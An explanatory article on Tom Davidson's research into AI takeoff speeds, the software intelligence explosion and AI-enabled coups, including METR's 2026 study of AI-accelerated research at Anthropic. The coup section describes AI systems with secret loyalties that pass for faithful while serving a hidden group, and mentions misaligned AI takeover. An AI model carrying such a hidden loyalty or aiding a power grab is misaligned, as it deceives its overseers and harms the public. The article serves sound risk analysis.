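# Tom Davidson's research on AI-enabled coups and intelligence explosions

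## Tom Davidson's research and the feedback loop at its centre

Tom Davidson is a senior research fellow at Forethought, a research nonprofit that studies how to prepare for very fast progress in artificial intelligence (AI). On his website, he names two main themes of his recent work. One is the speed of AI takeoff, or how quickly AI would go from roughly matching people to far exceeding them. The other is AI-enabled coups, in which one person or a small group illegitimately seizes state power with the help of advanced AI. His work on takeoff uses tools from growth economics, and nearly all of it depends on a feedback loop in which better AI does more AI research, which then produces better AI.

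Davidson did his early forecasting work at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. His Forethought staff profile, *Tom Davidson*, also lists a research scientist post at the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. By March 2025 he was publishing at Forethought. Several of his main papers on the feedback loop came out that month, and a report on AI-enabled coups, written with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, followed in April. He has also sat on the board of Epoch, a research group whose measurements of AI trends he uses for many of the numbers in his models.

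### From economic growth to AI takeoff

In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, published in March 2021, Davidson estimated when artificial general intelligence (AGI), software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a person, might arrive. He used only the amount of effort that had gone into AI since 1956 and the fact that it had not yet produced AGI. He treated each year of research, or each increase in researchers' time or computing power, as a trial that could have produced AGI but did not. The estimate depends heavily on the probability of success assigned to the first trial. Laplace's rule of succession, a classic method for such problems, starts from 50% and gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson thought that starting point was far too high. After comparing AGI with other ambitious technologies, he chose a probability nearer 1 in 300 for a year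 of research. His central estimate for AGI by 2036 was about 8%, and he considered anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

A few months later, Davidson (2021) described the feedback loop in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, which considered whether the world economy could grow by 30% a year, ten times its modern rate. On the account he favours, for most of history more people had more ideas and used those ideas to feed more people, so growth sped up. Around 1880, families in rich countries began to have fewer children even as they grew wealthier, which broke the loop, and growth settled at a steady rate. AI that could replace human workers, including scientists, would restore the loop, because new ideas would lead to more AI systems, which would produce more ideas. He gave explosive growth this century a probability of at least 10%. He acknowledged that the historical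 evidence is thin. Figures for the distant past are very uncertain, and many economists attribute the acceleration to a one-off change around the industrial revolution, which gives less reason to expect another.

Two years later he turned to AI research in particular. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) measured takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and AI that could automate all of them. He expressed the gap between the two in *effective compute*, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. If newer algorithms need a tenth of the computation to train an equally good model, the same chips supply ten times the effective compute. His best guess for the gap was a factor of 10,000, or four orders of magnitude, though he found anything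 from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible.

To find the speed, he simulated three quantities that multiply together: software efficiency, computation per dollar, and developers' spending on their largest training run. In a simple calculation, the gap took about eight years to cross with human investment alone. When he let AI take over a growing share of research and of the wider economy in the model, his best-guess inputs gave five years, and the median over many random draws of the inputs was about three. The median date for AGI was 2043, ten years earlier than in Bio Anchors, the 2020 forecast by his colleague Ajeya Cotra that he had built on.

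Cotra and Davidson's forecast was too slow, mostly because they underestimated algorithmic progress. They had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten. Their estimates of spending and chip prices were close, but they assumed that algorithms would become 30% more efficient each year, and the real figure was about 200%. Davidson had called his assumption conservative and warned that a faster rate would bring AGI forward by two to five years. When the analyst John Crox reran the model with Epoch's newer figures for all the inputs, the predicted date moved thirteen years earlier, to 2030.

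Davidson's 2025 papers pick up roughly where that simulation stopped. The older model covered chip research, spending and the gradual automation of tasks, and focused mainly on the run-up to AGI. The newer work concentrates on what happens after AI has taken over AI research, and it treats software in more detail. "Software" here means every source of AI progress other than more computing power, including algorithms, data, training methods and the tools built around a model. This period begins with what Davidson and his co-author Daniel Eth call ASARA ("AI Systems for AI R&D Automation"), which is AI that can do all the work of an AI company's human researchers. If ASARA then sets off accelerating progress on a fixed stock of hardware, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calls the result a software intelligence explosion.

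### Three loops and who controls them

AI could improve more about AI than its software. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops by what the AI works on and how long each cycle takes.

In the software loop, AI systems devise better algorithms and produce better data. Training a leading model takes about three months, and improvements that developers add after training take less time. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of firms such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, so the same factories make better chips. The factories must adopt the new technology and then make a large stock of chips, which takes many months. In the chip production loop, robots build and run the factories and even mine the raw materials, but a new factory takes years to build.

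Davidson and colleagues expect companies to automate the loops in that order. Software work is entirely virtual, and AI companies can gather training data from their own staff. Much of the knowledge behind chips passes from master to apprentice inside other firms, and testing it requires physical experiments. Chip production needs advanced robotics, where progress has been slow.

The software loop is the quickest of the three but also the most likely to slow down. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of accelerating progress at roughly 50% for software alone and at 90% for all three loops together, leaving aside regulation and other human constraints. If the software loop proves too weak, an intelligence explosion could still come later, through better chips or more factories.

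But it would then involve many more companies and countries. Better chips depend on companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. More factories also depend on mining, construction and energy, and could draw in China and the Gulf states. A company running the software loop needs only its algorithms and the chips it already has. It can make a lot of progress without new supplies, so suppliers have little leverage over it. Davidson and colleagues therefore think that a software explosion would concentrate power the most, possibly in one country or even one company, and most likely in the United States, where most of the chips and leading developers are. They add that the explosion must be large enough for the frontrunner to pull very far ahead. If it ends early, further progress depends on the slower loops, which many companies and countries control.

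### The equations behind the software loop

Whether it would fizzle is a question about rates. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, put the software loop into a standard growth model. To fix the starting point, they define ASARA as AI that could replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Research labour therefore rises 900-fold at the outset. After that, three equations govern the loop:

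dS/dt = a · R^λ · S^(1 − β)

R = (bL)^α · (cC)^(1 − α)

L = d · S

S is the level of software, and dS/dt is the speed at which it improves. That speed depends on research effort, R, and on how good the software already is. Research effort combines cognitive labour, L, with the computing power available for experiments, C, which stays fixed. The third equation completes the feedback loop because AI now does the research, so labour grows in step with software. The constants a, b, c and d only set the units and the starting pace.

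Davidson and Houlden's central value for α, the weight of labour relative to experiments, is 0.5. With experiments held fixed, doubling labour therefore raises research effort by only about 41%.

The exponent λ stands for "stepping on toes". When many researchers work at once, they get in each other's way or duplicate each other's work, and some steps have to wait for others, so doubling the effort less than doubles the pace. Davidson and Houlden set λ at 0.6 and say they know of no good evidence for its value. It applies to extra copies of a researcher but not to faster thinking, so the two halves of the ASARA definition have different effects. In their equations, 30 times as many researchers speed up software progress 2.8-fold, while researchers who think 30 times faster speed it up 5.5-fold. Combining the two gives 900 times the labour but only about a 15-fold speed-up. After weighing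 other methods, they settle on a more cautious median of eight-fold.

Multiplying λ by α gives p = 0.3, the combined effect of extra parallel labour. Twice the labour makes software improve about 23% faster.

Against this stands β, at 0.25, which represents ideas getting harder to find. Researchers pick the easy improvements first, and each doubling of software, taken by itself, lowers the growth rate by about 16%. So when software doubles, the doubled AI workforce adds 23% to the pace and the scarcer ideas take away 16% of what results. The net effect is a gain of about 3.5%. In general, each doubling of software takes

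2^(p(1/r − 1))

times as long as the one before, where r = λα/β.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, define r, the returns to software R&D, as the number of times output doubles when total effort to date doubles. Their example is the human population, which took about 1,100 years to grow from 200 million to 400 million, 660 years to double again, and then 140, 60 and 40 years for the next three doublings. Each doubling of the population more than doubled what people could support, so r was above 1. For AI software, progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential at a steady rate.

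The second equation assumes that research effort can grow without limit if labour does, even with experiments fixed, because more thought can always make up for some of the missing experiments. Davidson and Houlden flag this assumption as important, and sceptics of a software explosion dispute it.

### A worked example

These illustrative figures hold r constant. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. If software supplied half of that growth, counted in orders of magnitude, then it doubled about every 7.2 months. An eightfold speed-up from ASARA would cut this to 0.9 months. With p = 0.3 and r = 1.2, each doubling takes about 3% less time than the last, so software doubles about 17 times in the first year. At the recent overall rate, with chips and software both improving, that much progress takes roughly five years. With r = 1, the doubling time stays constant, and the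 first year produces about four years of progress at the recent overall rate.

| r (constant) | Progress in the first year | Progress in the second year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | about 3 years' worth | about 2 years' worth |
| 1.0 | about 4 years' worth | about 4 years' worth |
| 1.2 | about 5 years' worth | about 15 years' worth |

Most of the progress in the first year comes from the initial jump, and even a feedback loop that is slowing down produces three years of progress. By the second year, r matters far more. At r = 1.2, the calculation diverges, giving infinitely good software after about 26 months.

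Real software cannot improve without limit, so in Davidson and Houlden's simulations r falls by a fixed amount with every doubling and reaches zero at a ceiling. They also define a doubling differently, as any improvement worth as much as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same chips, including gains in ability. Measured this way, software has recently doubled every three months, and a constant r of 1.2 would send it to infinity within 11 months of ASARA. The results therefore depend heavily on where the ceiling lies, how r falls on the way there, and the starting value of r, for which 1.2 is the middle of a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

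An intelligence explosion could make a coup easier by increasing the leading company's advantage. Suppose one company is three months ahead of its nearest rival, and both go through the same explosion three months apart. If progress runs at four or five times the recent rate, the lead becomes equal to a year or more of progress at the recent rate. If r stays above 1, the gap in ability keeps widening even though the gap in time stays the same. Davidson and colleagues warn that the leaders of the frontrunning project could use its AI to carry out a coup. By then, those few people might command an AI workforce more capable than anything available to their competitors or to the government meant to hold them in check.

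## How fast AI progress could become, and what could limit it

How large that advantage could grow depends heavily on r, the returns to software R&D. Researchers can estimate r before ASARA exists because people have been improving AI software for decades. If software and research effort both grew at steady rates, r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort.

Daniel Eth and Davidson made such estimates in their March 2025 Forethought paper. The roughest covers computer algorithms of every kind. The median algorithm for large datasets became about 28% more efficient each year, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7% a year. That gives an r of about 4, which they advise readers to treat with particular caution.

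### Estimating r

Epoch estimated that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, though anything from 5 to 14 months fits the data. The estimate leaves out improvements that developers add after training. A separate, informal analysis found that the cost of running equally good models had halved about every 3.6 months since late 2021, but cheaper chips and lower profit margins explain part of that drop. Eth and Davidson chose a halving time of six months, between the two estimates. Their figure counts only efficiency gains, so it is longer than the three months that Davidson and Houlden later used.

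Research effort is harder to measure. Epoch used the number of researchers in a field, which doesn't account for changes in how good they are. Its central estimate of r for image recognition was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its estimates for other fields ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logical formulas. Language models are the most likely basis for ASARA, but Eth and Davidson had only a preliminary internal analysis of them from Epoch, in which r was at least as high as for image recognition.

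Eth and Davidson then adjusted these numbers. Gains from better training algorithms multiply with gains from better tools and from running models faster, which could raise r by up to a factor of two. New abilities, which efficiency figures largely miss, could plausibly double it again. This gave a range of about 1 to 4. They then cut the range to about 0.5 to 2, because researchers had made all this progress while their computing power was growing, and it would stay fixed in a software intelligence explosion. The measurements put r near 1, and whether it is above or below 1 depends on adjustments based on judgement.

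Later estimates are similar. In the policy paper *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues, including Davidson and Eth, cite work by Ho and Whitfill that found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. If r stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be advancing ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. Ho and Whitfill called for experiments to inform the debate in their 2025 piece, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*.

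### The 2025 simulation

Davidson and Houlden combined r with two other uncertain inputs and ran their model many times with values drawn at random.

| Input | Range | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress from ASARA | 2 to 32 times, median 8 | Surveys of AI researchers, lists of specific gains, a simple economic model |
| r when ASARA arrives | 0.4 to 3.6, median 1.2 | Past research effort and software progress, adjusted for compute bottlenecks and smarter AI |
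| Room for improvement before software reaches its limits | 6 to 16 orders of magnitude | Comparison with human learning, then guesswork |

The draws of r range from 0.4 to 3.6 and give equal weight to equal ratios, so r is as likely to fall between 0.5 and 1 as between 1 and 2. About 58% of draws are above 1. The paper's roughly 60% chance that progress accelerates after the initial jump therefore follows directly from the range chosen for r.

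In about 60% of the runs, software alone produced at least three years of AI progress within one year, and in about 20% it produced at least ten years. It produced at least three years of progress within four months in about 40% of the runs, and at least ten years in about 10%. A year of progress here means a year at the recent overall rate. Software supplied about half of that recent progress, so producing three years of AI progress through software alone takes about six years' worth of software progress.

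Three years of progress led from GPT-2, whose output was mostly incoherent, to the first ChatGPT, and another three led to o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. Davidson and Houlden also illustrated what six years of progress might mean with a guess by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. A developer might go from 30,000 AI researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, to 30 million that are considerably more capable and think 120 times as fast as a person. They put the chance of an intelligence explosion faster than the main forecast behind *AI 2027*, a well-known 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress, at only about 20%. Thirty years of progress in one year would require either 30 orders of magnitude of software gains or a completely new way of building AI.

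They call the model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and say they put little faith in its exact numbers. The most uncertain input is how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. They estimated that training could become about 10,000 times more efficient before AI learned as efficiently as a person, and then guessed how much further efficiency could rise. The model extends past trends smoothly and does not describe how AI would improve software, so it doesn't account for dead ends or breakthroughs. It also assumes that nobody slows progress by pausing to check whether the new systems are safe or legal. Holding hardware constant makes the model underestimate progress, since a real developer would probably keep adding chips.

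### Experiments and computing power

The model's most disputed assumption is that more thought can always make up for a shortage of experiments. Economists describe how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, which Davidson and Houlden set at 1. A common formula allows other values:

R = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ), with elasticity 1/(1 − ρ)

Suppose that labour L and experiment compute C both start at 1, and L then grows without limit while C stays fixed. At an elasticity of 0.5, research effort R can never more than double. At about 0.83, it can grow 32-fold. With the stepping-on-toes exponent at 0.6, these ceilings would limit the speed-up from extra AI researchers to about 1.5-fold at the lower elasticity and eightfold at the higher one. After that, progress would slow as ideas became harder to find. Small differences in elasticity therefore have a large effect on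 the possible speed-up, but at any value below 1 the acceleration eventually ends.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubted in 2025 that a software explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress. Davidson and Houlden expect it to last for at least several. Eth and Davidson had already suggested ways to get more out of a fixed amount of hardware. As software becomes more efficient, each experiment needs less computing power. Developers can also run small experiments and extrapolate, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. A large AI workforce could catch bugs before an experiment starts and end the experiment once the answer is clear. It could also favour research that needs little computing power, such as building better tools around an existing model.

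These replies work well if small experiments are informative, but less well if researchers must test ideas at nearly the scale of the leading model. More efficient software reduces the compute needed to match an older model, but a leading model can still take as much hardware to train as before, so the number of tests at that scale barely rises. Whitfill and Wu estimated in 2025 how far labour can replace compute. Chan and colleagues conclude from Whitfill and Wu's work that a software explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. The data are limited, and it is unclear whether experiments must grow that way.

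Past data may also overstate what r would be with hardware fixed. Some algorithms may work only at a certain scale, so each increase in computing power may have given researchers new easy improvements to find. That supply would then stop. Eth and Davidson raised this possibility but did not resolve it.

### Training time, data and stubborn tasks

Even with enough experiments, a developer may have to train each new generation of AI from scratch, which can take three months or more. Eth and Davidson answer that a developer can use part of each efficiency gain to finish training sooner. After a 30-fold gain, for example, it could cut training time to a third and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a more powerful model. If the first run took three months and each later run took two-thirds as long as the last, even an endless series of runs would finish within nine months, so retraining would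 delay an explosion without preventing it. When Davidson and Houlden added retraining to their simulation, their broad conclusion held. Developers can also keep improving a model after its main training, though Chan and colleagues say nobody knows how far that can go.

A shortage of data could also limit progress. Chan and colleagues say that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028, and that people may struggle to produce useful examples for AI that is better than they are. In mathematics and programming, developers now let models generate their own attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. This method suits AI research because AI agents can make a change, run a test and see whether performance improved. It suits biology less because laboratory results arrive slowly and cost more. A shortage of data may therefore do little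 to stop AI from getting better at AI research, but slow its progress in many other fields.

Some research tasks may also resist automation. In July 2026, Davidson and the economists Basil Halperin, Tom Houlden and Anton Korinek modelled a network of software and hardware research. Chan and colleagues report their finding that fast enough automation in both could in principle set off an explosion even if some tasks remained hard to automate. No one has good data on which tasks would remain hard. In another paper that month, Cunningham and colleagues considered whether existing productivity gains were large enough to start an explosion. Drawing on that paper, Chan and colleagues conclude that the gains had not reached that threshold but that newer systems were probably approaching it.

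### METR's study of Anthropic

By late 2026, AI was doing enough AI research for outsiders to look for its effect on the pace of progress. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that the share of its R&D work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision had risen from 1% in March to 26% in August. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic for 11 weeks from August to October. METR staff examined data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

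Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's score had been rising about 1.9 times as fast as before.

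Lorica notes that this number ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR suggested that the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

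METR tentatively guessed that AI assistance caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. A change of method can also speed up progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

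Outsiders cannot check METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other developers move faster. METR also saw no bottleneck likely to stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

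Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the study, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the overall pace of AI progress requires a much larger boost to researchers' productivity. If training compute grows at its old rate, software must improve roughly two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. If experiments and labour matter equally, labour must rise by the square of that, or four to nine times. Researchers also use up easy ideas faster, so Cotra estimates that the boost needed today is perhaps tenfold. In informal polls, Anthropic staff reported that AI made them about 12 times as fast.

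### Three readings of the evidence

The strongest reaction came from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. The 0.7 increase is roughly 80% of the extra 0.9. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 below 4%, even in their most aggressive forecast.

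All the forecasters in the group now expect AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Among the several methods they used, a simple extrapolation of the recent rate of progress gave 2027, and extending the trend in staff members' estimates of their speed-up gave mid-2028.

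In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) agrees that full automation is closer than he had thought. He also asks whether progress would keep accelerating afterwards if hardware stayed fixed. To answer this, he traces a loop in which better AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI.

He changed his mind most about how much labour better AI supplies. ECI scores rose by as much as they had in about two years of earlier progress, and this added more labour than he had expected. He also thinks research effort improves AI somewhat more than he had believed, since factors other than extra effort seem to have contributed to the speed-up. These two conclusions partly trade off, because someone who doubts that AI has supplied much labour has to explain the faster progress in another way, perhaps by higher returns to research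 effort.

He changed his mind much less about whether labour can make up for limited experiments. A twofold speed-up without faster growth in training compute counts against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps. But it does not test the view he finds more plausible, that a shortage of compute caps progress at several times today's pace, or show what would happen if progress depends on algorithms that work only at ever larger scales. He writes that an intelligence explosion is "far from inevitable" and that the evidence "could still go either way". He is less confident of one than the AI Futures Project is, though he expects full automation to make progress much faster even if it does not keep accelerating.

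The economist Karthik Tadepalli at first accepted most of METR's findings but later came to doubt them. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli 2026) points out that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in experiment compute. A company whose researchers had become more productive would have good reason to give them more compute for experiments. In one model by Greenblatt, if experiment compute grew at twice its usual rate and nothing else changed, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast. Tadepalli expects experiment compute to explain about as much of the acceleration as AI assistance does.

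This objection also affects Davidson's reading. He says his conclusions would weaken if hiring or the growth of experiment compute had sped up significantly. If Anthropic gave its researchers far more compute for experiments, the twofold speed-up would be weak evidence of what AI labour could achieve on fixed hardware. Chan and colleagues had called for companies to report how they divide R&D spending between people, experiments and running AI, because researchers need those figures to estimate r.

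Tadepalli also doubts the staff polls. He uses a measure of speed-up that Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes as equivalent to employees working several hours for every hour that passes. He calculates that if this speed-up were sevenfold, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers about such a trade, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's staff to use the latest AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. Tadepalli translates this into a speed-up of only 1.3 times. His comparison probably understates the effect of AI, since GPT-5.2 was already useful, but it casts serious doubt on speed-ups of 7 or 12 times.

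Google DeepMind's recent return to the front of the field also troubles Davidson. If better internal models gave Anthropic and OpenAI a decisive research advantage, a rival with weaker internal models should have struggled to catch up. He acknowledges that DeepMind may still be behind in unreleased models.

His broadest objection is about the step from AI that excels at AI research to AI that beats experts at nearly everything. The AI Futures Project treats this step as one more stage of AI research. People who expect slower progress argue that AI would first need data from other fields. METR's study of well-defined tasks at one AI company is not evidence for either side.

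## How a small group could use AI to seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson's April 2025 report with Finnveden and Hadshar, considers AI that surpasses the best human experts in the fields that matter most for seizing power, such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. AI could reach this level before it beats experts at nearly everything. Davidson and his co-authors conclude that such AI could make a coup possible even in an established democracy. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officers and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects.

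### Why rulers need other people

To stay in power, even dictators need soldiers to fight for them and civil servants to carry out their orders, and any of these people can refuse. AI that did the same work could remove that check.

In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview by Daniel Filan (2025), Davidson describes two main kinds of coup. In a military coup, officers use troops to replace the government abruptly. In an executive coup, a head of state removes the limits on their own power, for instance by filling the courts and legislature with loyalists. A gradual executive coup is a form of democratic backsliding. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which was a healthy democracy for decades but had become authoritarian by 2020.

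Davidson takes his account of military coups from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers don't want to fight one another, so most back whichever side they expect to win. Plotters therefore try to make their victory look certain. They seize a radio station, announce that the senior generals support them, and rely on nobody contradicting them. A tenth of the army can succeed this way even if most of the other soldiers prefer the old government, because those soldiers don't know what their colleagues think and asking is dangerous.

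After a coup, the new rulers still need the country to function. Davidson mentions a case in Ghana where discontent became so widespread that the military handed power back to a more democratic government. With capable enough AI, the officers might have replaced the people who would not cooperate.

Davidson told Filan that mature democracies have resisted military coups well but look less secure against executive ones. American soldiers are strongly loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be too. A president planning to seize power illegally could therefore expect little help from them, but the builders of an automated army would determine its loyalties.

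### Three risk factors

*AI-Enabled Coups* names three risk factors: singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access.

Singular loyalty means that an AI workforce openly obeys one leader or a small group above law and institutions. A head of state might require AI systems throughout the civil service to follow the leader's instructions. The leader would then no longer need officials who have their own ethical limits, or an ideology that keeps a broad coalition together. Imposing this openly takes a lot of political power, which a head of state may already have.

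A company's chief executive has no such authority over the government, so AI that served the executive would have to hide its loyalty. An AI system has a secret loyalty if it appears to serve its institution but is disposed to serve someone else. The plotters' main risk is discovery. Davidson points out that someone could run a better test on a stored copy of the model five years later and expose the scheme. In 2025 he thought AI systems were too unreliable for anyone to succeed with a secret loyalty that was very hard to detect.

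Exclusive access means only a few people can use the most powerful AI capabilities. AI companies have it by default because they build each model and decide when to release it, whereas a head of state would have to intervene heavily in development to get it. Companies already use models they have not released, and METR's study of Anthropic drew on data about some of them.

Each factor can help bring about the others. A group with exclusive access could ask its AI how to get loyal systems into the army and the ministries, through a political campaign or in secret. Those systems could then help the group deny its rivals access to the best models. AI that helps build its own successors might also pass a secret loyalty on to them, though Davidson says researchers still need to work out how hard that would be.

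Filan asked why other people wouldn't use powerful AI of their own to stop a coup. If the plotters have exclusive access, their opponents have no comparable AI. If AI systems are loyal to the plotters, even opponents with equally good AI could not install it on robots that the government controls, or give it a ministry's legal powers. Davidson thinks a coup could succeed even if only 10% of the systems acted for the plotters, provided the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

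### Four routes through the armed forces

The simplest military route is a flawed command structure, in which AI-controlled forces answer to one person. This requires no secrecy, but it works only if the armed forces already have enough autonomous weapons to act without most soldiers' consent, and if the AI systems were not built to refuse illegal orders.

In an example Davidson gave Filan, rising tension with China leads the United States to rush AI into its military. The president says that military AI should obey the commander-in-chief, just as drones have never checked whether an order was legal. Critics object that this would make a coup possible, but the president has a record of punishing opponents and gets the policy through.

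After that, the president ignores the courts and the legislature more and more openly. When protesters gather, drones clear the streets, probably without shooting everyone, since the president still benefits from looking legitimate. Officials who refuse to go along lose their jobs or go to prison, and AI replaces them. None of this requires a brilliant AI strategist. Davidson believes that such a robot army would violate the Constitution's intent, but he isn't confident that the text forbids it, because its drafters did not have robots in mind.

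Using secret loyalties to take control of the military is technically much harder. The plotters' AI would need a large role in designing or running military systems, and the company's own staff, outside testers and the military would all have to miss its secret loyalty. That loyalty would also have to carry over to the specialised systems that control the weapons. Davidson expects a real force to include hundreds of different AI systems running hundreds of kinds of equipment. Contractors might have people or less powerful AI review the designs, and the military already looks for foreign interference. He thinks it may be impossible to predict whether a plot would work, which could discourage a company from trying.

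Davidson knows of no arms manufacturer that has used its own weapons to stage a coup. He suggests this is because soldiers loyal to the state operate the weapons and several competing companies supply them. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, and he thinks one to three companies could end up with all the most powerful AI. If one company's AI built every military system, that company would be a single point of failure.

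Hacking could give plotters control of an automated force that they neither commanded nor built. To succeed, they would need much better cyber capabilities than the defenders, and the force would have to contain weaknesses that the defenders had not found. The plotters might only have to take over part of the force if they could disable the rest. This route depends heavily on exclusive access to more capable AI. Cotra (2026) points out in *Could a company overpower nations?* that AI can now find a huge range of vulnerabilities in important software, and that developers have to use AI to find and patch them fast enough. If both sides have similar AI, the defenders have a chance to fix the flaws first.

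A group could also secretly build its own force instead of getting AI loyal to it into the regular army. It would need AI that could design far better weapons, factories that could make them quickly, and some way to hide the work or make it look legitimate. Davidson imagines automated factories set up as part of a military research project. But he thinks this works only if superintelligent AI could achieve a great deal with little physical infrastructure, an idea he calls "sci-fi-esque". Cotra considers it plausible that a company with exclusive access could rapidly develop weapons that threaten the US military, depending on how fast AI improves.

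### Conventional coups and backsliding

A leader could also use AI to get further with familiar methods of seizing power, even before robots replace soldiers. The leader would need to already hold a political position and have AI that gives them an advantage over the opposition. Executive coups usually involve a long struggle, with many chances for the opposition to win. In Venezuela, opponents jailed the leader for a time. AI could help at every stage by providing better advice and more persuasive messages, and loyal AI could then replace officials who resisted.

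In 2025, Davidson was surprised by how persuasive AI had become. He recalled an experiment on a Reddit debating forum in which AI-written comments scored far better than most people's. He expected AI to get good at strategic planning later than at programming and mathematics, because a program can be tested immediately, while the results of a political decision take time to appear and are hard to interpret.

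Davidson thinks countries that are already fairly autocratic, such as China and Russia, are at very large risk because their leaders have already taken perhaps half or more of the necessary steps. AI might make an existing autocracy permanent without any obvious moment of seizure. He thinks American companies would only delay the problem by refusing to sell AI to such governments, because China would eventually develop powerful AI and could sell it to other autocracies.

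### From one country to the world

A coup in a leading AI power could affect every other country. Davidson argues that the United States is unlikely to use an AI lead to dominate the world completely while power at home remains divided. Many influential Americans value democracy, trade and good relations with allies, and competition between American companies would hold down the price of AI abroad. A dictator could force those companies to charge extortionate prices and could set foreign policy without regard for anyone else. Filan adds that people who stage coups are probably more aggressive than average.

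Democracies might still have an economic advantage because they spread decisions among many people. Davidson answers that a dictator could keep markets for most decisions and place loyal AI at the important points, though he hasn't worked out whether this would succeed.

Faster growth could make a leading country's advantage much larger. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) write that an intelligence explosion could be followed by an "industrial explosion", in which robots and factories build more robots and factories. If AI also restores the feedback loop between output and new ideas that Davidson described in 2021, a larger economy could grow faster than a smaller one.

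Suppose one economy is twice the size of its rival, and each economy's percentage growth rate is proportional to its size. The larger one starts out growing at 10% a year and the smaller one at 5%.

| Time from the start | Larger economy relative to its rival |
|---|---|
| Start | 2 times |
| 5 years | 3 times |
| 8 years | 6 times |
| 9 years | 11 times |

If both had grown at the same steady percentage, the larger economy would still be only twice the size of the smaller one after nine years. With accelerating growth, a country could dominate the world economy without conquering anyone. The calculation leaves out trade, copied technology and alliances, which could help rivals keep up. It also leaves out limits on land, energy and raw materials. A dictator who depended on foreign chip suppliers would need their cooperation until domestic factories could replace them, and rival states could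 act in the meantime.

A coup in a less powerful country would probably matter much less to the rest of the world, however terrible it was for the people living there. Davidson notes that the dictator might still stay in power permanently by making a deal with a country such as the United States.

### How likely is it?

When Filan asked how likely an AI-enabled coup was in the United States, Davidson said 10% but called the number "very made up". He gave no time limit. He gives roughly the same probability to AI takeover, in which misaligned AI systems seize power for themselves.

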